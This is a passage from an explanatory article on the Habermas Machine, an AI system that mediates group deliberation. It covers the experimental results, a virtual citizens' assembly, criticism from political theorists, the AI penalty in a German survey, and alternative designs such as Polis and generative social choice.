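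Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. In the first statements, their opinions had a weight of 0.29, equal to their share. In the revised statements, the weight rose to 0.36. Probably the first statement leaned towards the majority, the minority objected, and the revision reflected the objections. Participants as a whole preferred the revised statements, so the extra weight does not seem to have reduced the majority's support.

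The encoder measures opinions imprecisely. An opinion's place on the line between yes and no accounted for only 41% of the variation in how participants rated their own positions. A text can also be in the right place on that line while omitting the minority's main argument. The outside raters saw no advantage for the machine in including the minority view, but they were judging first drafts, so their finding does not contradict the minority's higher weight after critiques. The team did not report a similar test of the revised statements by outsiders.

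Participants moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority in 20% to 26%. If everyone were equally likely to switch sides, minorities would grow more often, because majorities have more members who could switch. The gap between these figures therefore understates the tendency to move towards the majority.

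Tessler and colleagues checked whether people had moved because the machine showed them mostly majority-leaning statements, and found no relationship between the statements' lean and the shift in opinion. This makes a crude form of bias less likely but does not rule it out. Their claim that the machine avoids a "tyranny of the majority" holds for the wording of the statements, which gave dissenters more than their proportional share, but not in the same way for opinions, since dissenters were still more likely to give way.

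### The virtual citizens' assembly

All these participants came from an online recruitment platform. For the last experiment, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot deliberate on a public question. The foundation recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Group agreement rose again, and participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as the earlier cohorts had.

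Because all the groups had the same questions, the team could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
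| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. These analyses were exploratory, but chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one such shift across nine questions. Views on Brexit did not change at all. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

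Four of the five shifts went in a direction usually associated with the left, while the fifth, on national pride, went the other way. The pattern could reflect a political slant in the language model, though the team found no sign that groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements favoured it. But everyone in the assembly used the machine, so there was no group to show how opinions would have moved without it.

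The exercise also left out much of what a citizens' assembly normally does. Its members heard no experts and did no fact-finding. Tessler and colleagues say that the machine cannot check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it, and that ill-informed or harmful opinions may lead to an ill-informed or harmful statement. They reduced that risk by screening the questions, which an organiser dealing with a real dispute could not always do. They recommend using the machine only as part of a larger process, with carefully chosen participants.

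They had also tested groups of no more than five, all in the UK and discussing British issues. The paper calls the method scalable because newer models can take in a thousand opinions at once, but a model that can do this may not be able to find a statement that a thousand people will endorse. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) describes a talk by Tessler and Bakker in Boston, where an audience member asked whether the machine helps people reason their way to agreement or only refines the agreement they already have. Tessler replied that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with face-to-face discussion.

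## Criticism of the Habermas Machine and later tests, 2024 to 2026

Most of the published criticism of the Habermas Machine comes from political theorists and philosophers, who largely accept the experimental results but dispute their value. The fullest reply is the essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, which Tessler and colleagues presented at a Columbia University workshop in April 2025 and released in January 2026. Six of its eleven authors had worked on the *Science* paper. Chadwick did not co-write the essay, so its answers to the critics may not reflect his views.

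### Whether agreement is the right goal

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine's developers misunderstood the theorist they named it after. In Habermas's theory, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, because someone who only wants to impose a position isn't arguing. But a discussion can go well without reaching agreement, and any conclusion it reaches must stay open to challenge. Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. Palomo Hernández argues that a machine built to produce agreement has failed if people discover that their positions are irreconcilable, although that may be the most useful thing they could learn.

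In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) thinks that AI can benefit deliberation but doubts that it should take the form of a consensus generator. He raises questions about the nature of the agreement such a system produces, moral inclusivity, and people's practical autonomy. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as "communicative autonomy", roughly the idea that people should reach their views through their own exchange of reasons.

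Tessler and colleagues gave an early answer in the *Science* paper. They wrote that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse one because it fairly records a "settled disagreement". The 2026 essay develops this idea using "common ground" in the linguists' sense, meaning whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. A statement could then report what the group agrees and disagrees on, and a later vote or negotiation could start from there.

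This is a good answer about what such a machine could do, but a weaker defence of the one the team tested. The essay itself describes the 2024 statements as declarations of shared values, in the form "We believe...". The developers trained the machine on how much people liked its statements and did not test whether it could describe a disagreement accurately.

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that the designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked, and so decided before anyone took part that democracy aims at consensus. This criticism is only partly fair. The team trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, not to change their positions on the underlying question, so the narrowing of divisions was a finding. Still, they presented it as a benefit. A group that came away better informed but further apart would have counted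 as a failure on the measure of group agreement.

### Whether private writing is deliberation

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, thinks "deliberation" is the wrong word for what the participants did. In *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay for Communications of the ACM, he imagines citizens in isolated pods who develop policy by interacting only with the machine. He argues that deliberation is a social process that depends on trust and empathy, and that friction between people is valuable because it shows them what their opponents care about. He also criticizes the study for not measuring whether participants came to respect the people they disagreed with. He sees both the study and Democratic AI, DeepMind's earlier work on the investment game, as attempts to fix democracy by dealing with only part of it.

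Palomo Hernández makes a similar point. For each question, participants write twice and judge the machine's statements twice, always alone. If they change their minds, he argues, the cause must be a text that an algorithm predicted they would find acceptable, not an argument with their peers.

The 2026 essay concedes much of this, including that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust each other. In defence of private mediation, it cites surveys from the 2024 experiments. Participants more often than not felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and frequently said they had learned about other viewpoints. These answers partly address Sætra's worry about understanding, though they are self-reports and do not cover respect for opponents.

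Some evidence also suggests that participants influenced one another through the statements the machine wrote. The more strongly a person endorsed the final group statement, the more closely their later position followed the other members' starting positions. This correlation doesn't show whether people were responding to the reasons in the statement or to its wording.

The essay's argument is strongest for people who cannot take part in an assembly. It gives the example of the United States' rules for allocating donated kidneys, which patients, doctors and advocates helped to rewrite in a widely praised consultation that took 20 years. Few public questions get that much attention, and a decision usually affects many more people than can sit in an assembly. For most of those people, the realistic alternative to a thin online process is an opinion poll or no say at all. The essay also suggests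 that a human facilitator could edit first drafts written by the machine before the group sees them, which is close to the supporting role that Sætra would accept.

### Political choices in the design

In the experiments, the researchers chose the questions for deliberation by having a language model extend their own list of examples and then screening the results. Palomo Hernández argues that this violates the basic democratic principle that members of a group should control their own agenda. He notes that the examples included a question about horoscopes, and says that none were about regulating big technology companies. A model that extends such a list will also tend to reproduce what people already regard as controversial, and so miss issues that a community has not yet begun to argue about.

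He admits that choosing questions is not strictly part of the machine, since a real assembly could bring its own. This answers most of the objection about the agenda, but the filter remains a problem because the team has tested the machine only on questions that passed it.

His charge that the machine embodies a utilitarian idea of fairness is less accurate. It is based on the 2022 system's use of average scores, which the 2024 machine replaced with ranked votes. But part of the criticism applies to both systems. Each starts from the opinions people already hold, whereas theorists of deliberation expect discussion to help people work out what their opinions should be. Participants can reconsider during the critique round, but they are asked to find fault with the statement rather than with their own views.

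Palomo Hernández also asks why Google would want such a tool. He suggests that research on socially useful applications makes AI more appealing to the public and so weakens demands for regulation. He offers no evidence that this motive shaped the design, and his analysis relies entirely on what the designers published. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the argument to AI in citizens' assemblies generally. They object to treating democracy's troubles as technical problems, which in their view takes the politics out of deliberation and leaves the economic power behind AI unquestioned. A better voting rule would not answer that objection, since it concerns who owns and controls the system. The 2026 essay lists who should train and run an AI mediator as an open question.

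### Votes that a model predicts

The Habermas Machine's simulated election runs on guesses about how much each person would like each draft, not on votes people cast. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the table of these guesses an inferred "will matrix". Earlier online systems also guessed at missing votes, but they started from votes that people had cast on other statements in the same discussion. The Habermas Machine starts from a paragraph of opinion, and it is hard to inspect how it turns that paragraph into a score.

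Participants did, however, make the final choice themselves by ranking the four finalists. But the model had already selected each finalist from 16 drafts, eliminating 60 of the 64. If it predicted someone's opinion wrongly, the draft that person would have liked best may have been among those eliminated.

The 2026 essay warns that the model may make more of these errors with people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. More articulate members would then have more influence, even though everyone has an equal vote. The essay proposes showing participants the model's predictions so that they can correct them, and having the system ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. Both remedies would take participants some time, and both remain proposals.

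Revel and Pénigaud do not want to abandon these tools. They argue that a group has no single will to measure, only more or less reasonable representations of one, and that a machine's statement should therefore serve as a compass and never as a binding decision. They fear that people will rely too heavily on such statements, or that officials will use them to justify decisions already made. The 2026 essay also treats the machine's outputs as non-binding, calling them proposals that participants remain free to reject.

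### The reply built on Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argued that democratic reformers want three things that are hard to achieve together: mass participation, political equality, and thoughtful deliberation. A mass election gives everyone an equal vote but does not require voters to think about the issues. An open online forum lets many people argue, but organised or confident groups can dominate it. In Fishkin's own method, the deliberative poll, a representative sample of people receive balanced information and discuss it in small groups. This does well on equality and deliberation but is expensive to extend to large numbers of people. The 2026 essay discusses whether AI mediation could ease these trade-offs.

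On equality, it claims that fairness can be built into each part of the machine. The drafts should cover the range of opinions in the group, the predictions should be equally accurate for everyone, and the voting rule should be open to inspection and change. A designer could adopt a rule that gives minorities more weight. This is plausible, although in 2022 a stricter welfare function failed to help the least satisfied person. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for a rule that would guarantee minorities some influence in every possible group and let them avoid the statements they most dislike. Such a guarantee would be stronger than the *Science* study's result on minorities, which was an average over many groups. The paper also examines whether a small sample of drafts is enough when the number of possible statements is practically infinite.

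On participation, the essay notes that the leading models could take in about a thousand times more text in 2025 than in 2022. But it warns that a statement meant to satisfy a thousand people might be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether it reflected opinions the participants had expressed. Its preferred solution is to work in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then seek agreement among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

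Splitting people into groups creates a problem familiar from electoral districts. If each stage followed its majority, six people could carry a table, six tables a cluster, and six clusters the whole exercise, so 216 well-placed residents out of 1,000 could determine the result. The machine is supposed to find common ground and not just follow majorities, so the real danger is probably smaller. But a minority spread thinly across the tables could have its views weakened slightly at each stage, and the experiments cannot show by how much because they had only one level.

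The essay's claims about deliberation are its most speculative. The original machine did nothing to improve the information people relied on. The essay suggests that future systems could answer participants' factual questions, help them express their views, or let them add sourced notes to one another's claims, as users of X do with Community Notes. A helper that builds rapport with each citizen could also manipulate them, as the essay acknowledges, and one that corrects their facts could end up silencing unpopular views. Participants might also cheat, because the machine relies on people stating their opinions sincerely. Someone who used it repeatedly might learn to exaggerate in ways that pull the statement towards their own view. The volunteers had little reason to try this, since nothing was at stake in their discussions.

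The trilemma therefore remains, though AI may make it less severe. Most of the benefits hoped for in the essay depend on larger groups, better information and real political stakes, none of which the *Science* study tested.

### Whether people would take part

Everyone in the Habermas Machine experiments had agreed to join a study. To find out how a wider public might react, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025). The respondents were chosen to match the adult population in age, gender, region and education. Each read about six tasks in running a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating. The survey described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by human facilitators. After each description, respondents said how interested they would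 be in taking part and rated the likely quality of the process.

Respondents were less interested when AI did the task. The difference was small, at 0.30 points or about 0.15 of a standard deviation, but very unlikely to be due to chance. They also expected lower quality, by 0.29 points or about 0.22 of a standard deviation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. Respondents who saw large benefits and small risks in AI showed little or no penalty, so the people most likely to stay away are those who already distrust the technology. This could bias an assembly even if its organisers balanced it by age and education.

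In an exploratory breakdown by task, respondents were especially wary of AI that summarised arguments or aggregated opinions, which is roughly what the Habermas Machine does. They minded AI less for fact-checking, but the machine cannot do that.

The survey measured reactions to a description, and people who have used such a system may feel differently. The 2026 essay cites a 2023 study of Stanford's online deliberation platform, in which participants rated discussions run by an automated moderator about as highly as those run by people. The two findings could both be true. People may like AI mediation once they try it, but many may still decline to try it, which is a problem for an organiser who needs a representative group.

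Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg have raised the opposite concern, that participants may trust the machine too much. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suggested in a May 2025 letter to the journal that people may have rated the process well because it seemed objective, without understanding how much depended on design choices such as the ranking method. Sætra likewise fears that people will examine a statement less critically if they think its author is neutral. The German result is some evidence against this, since the mere mention of AI made people more suspicious, but they were judging a process in the abstract and not a finished text. A direct test would show everyone the same group statement, but tell some people that a person wrote it and others that a machine did.

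### Three other designs

Some of these objections apply to the goal of writing one statement for everybody, which other systems don't share. Polis, an online platform launched in 2014, maps a disagreement instead of resolving it. Participants post short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software reduces the table of votes to a few dimensions and groups people who vote alike. It then identifies the comments that distinguish each group and those that are popular in all of them. Taiwan used Polis to gather public views on how to regulate Uber.

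A comment can have the most supporters overall without having broad support across clusters. Suppose one cluster has 80 people and another has 20. A comment that appeals to 95% of the large cluster and 20% of the small one has 80 supporters. A comment that appeals to 60% of each has only 60, but it is the better candidate for common ground. Measures of support across clusters can also mislead. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who each agree entirely with their own side, except that one Republican and one Democrat share an opinion. That opinion could count as bridging the divide even though only two of the 200 people hold it.

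Polis lets participants see where they stand, and people write all the comments it shows. But participants do not have to respond to each other's reasons, and the software does not draft a compromise that none of them has thought of. Moderating a conversation and interpreting the results has also taken a lot of human work.

Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write a list of statements instead of one. As Revel and Pénigaud explain it, the designer chooses the number of statements, and each should represent an equal share of the group. With 100 people and five statements, each should represent 20 people. The model looks for a statement that 20 people would like as much as possible. The system sets aside the 20 people it predicts will like that statement most, then repeats the process with the rest.

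Fish and colleagues proved that this satisfies a version of a condition called justified representation. In its basic form, for *n* people and *k* statements, the condition requires that whenever at least *n/k* people all approve of some statement, at least one of them approves of a statement on the list. In the example, any 20 people who share a view are guaranteed at least this minimal representation. When the list has only one statement, *n/k* is the whole group, so the condition does not protect minorities. Proportional representation of this kind therefore needs several statements, and a group that wants a single text to act on will still have to choose among them or combine them.

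The proof also relies on predicted ratings, so its guarantee depends on how accurately the model predicts what people like. Fish and colleagues compared the resulting statements with ones that a language model wrote directly from a prompt, and participants liked the two about equally. This suggests that elaborate selection may add little to a statement's popularity, and that its main value is the guarantee of fairness. It is also a reason to doubt that the Habermas Machine's simulated election would improve a newer model's statements as much as it improved Chinchilla's.

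*Habermolt* (2026), the most radical of the three designs, has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It notes that AI has made mediators faster without saving participants any effort. They still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention limits how many can take part. Delegating this work could let far more people be represented. It would also strengthen the objection about predicted votes, because a representative has to predict how its owner would respond to arguments the owner has never read. Citizens who don't follow the discussion themselves would also lose the chance to change their minds, which critics such as Palomo Hernández consider much of the reason to deliberate.
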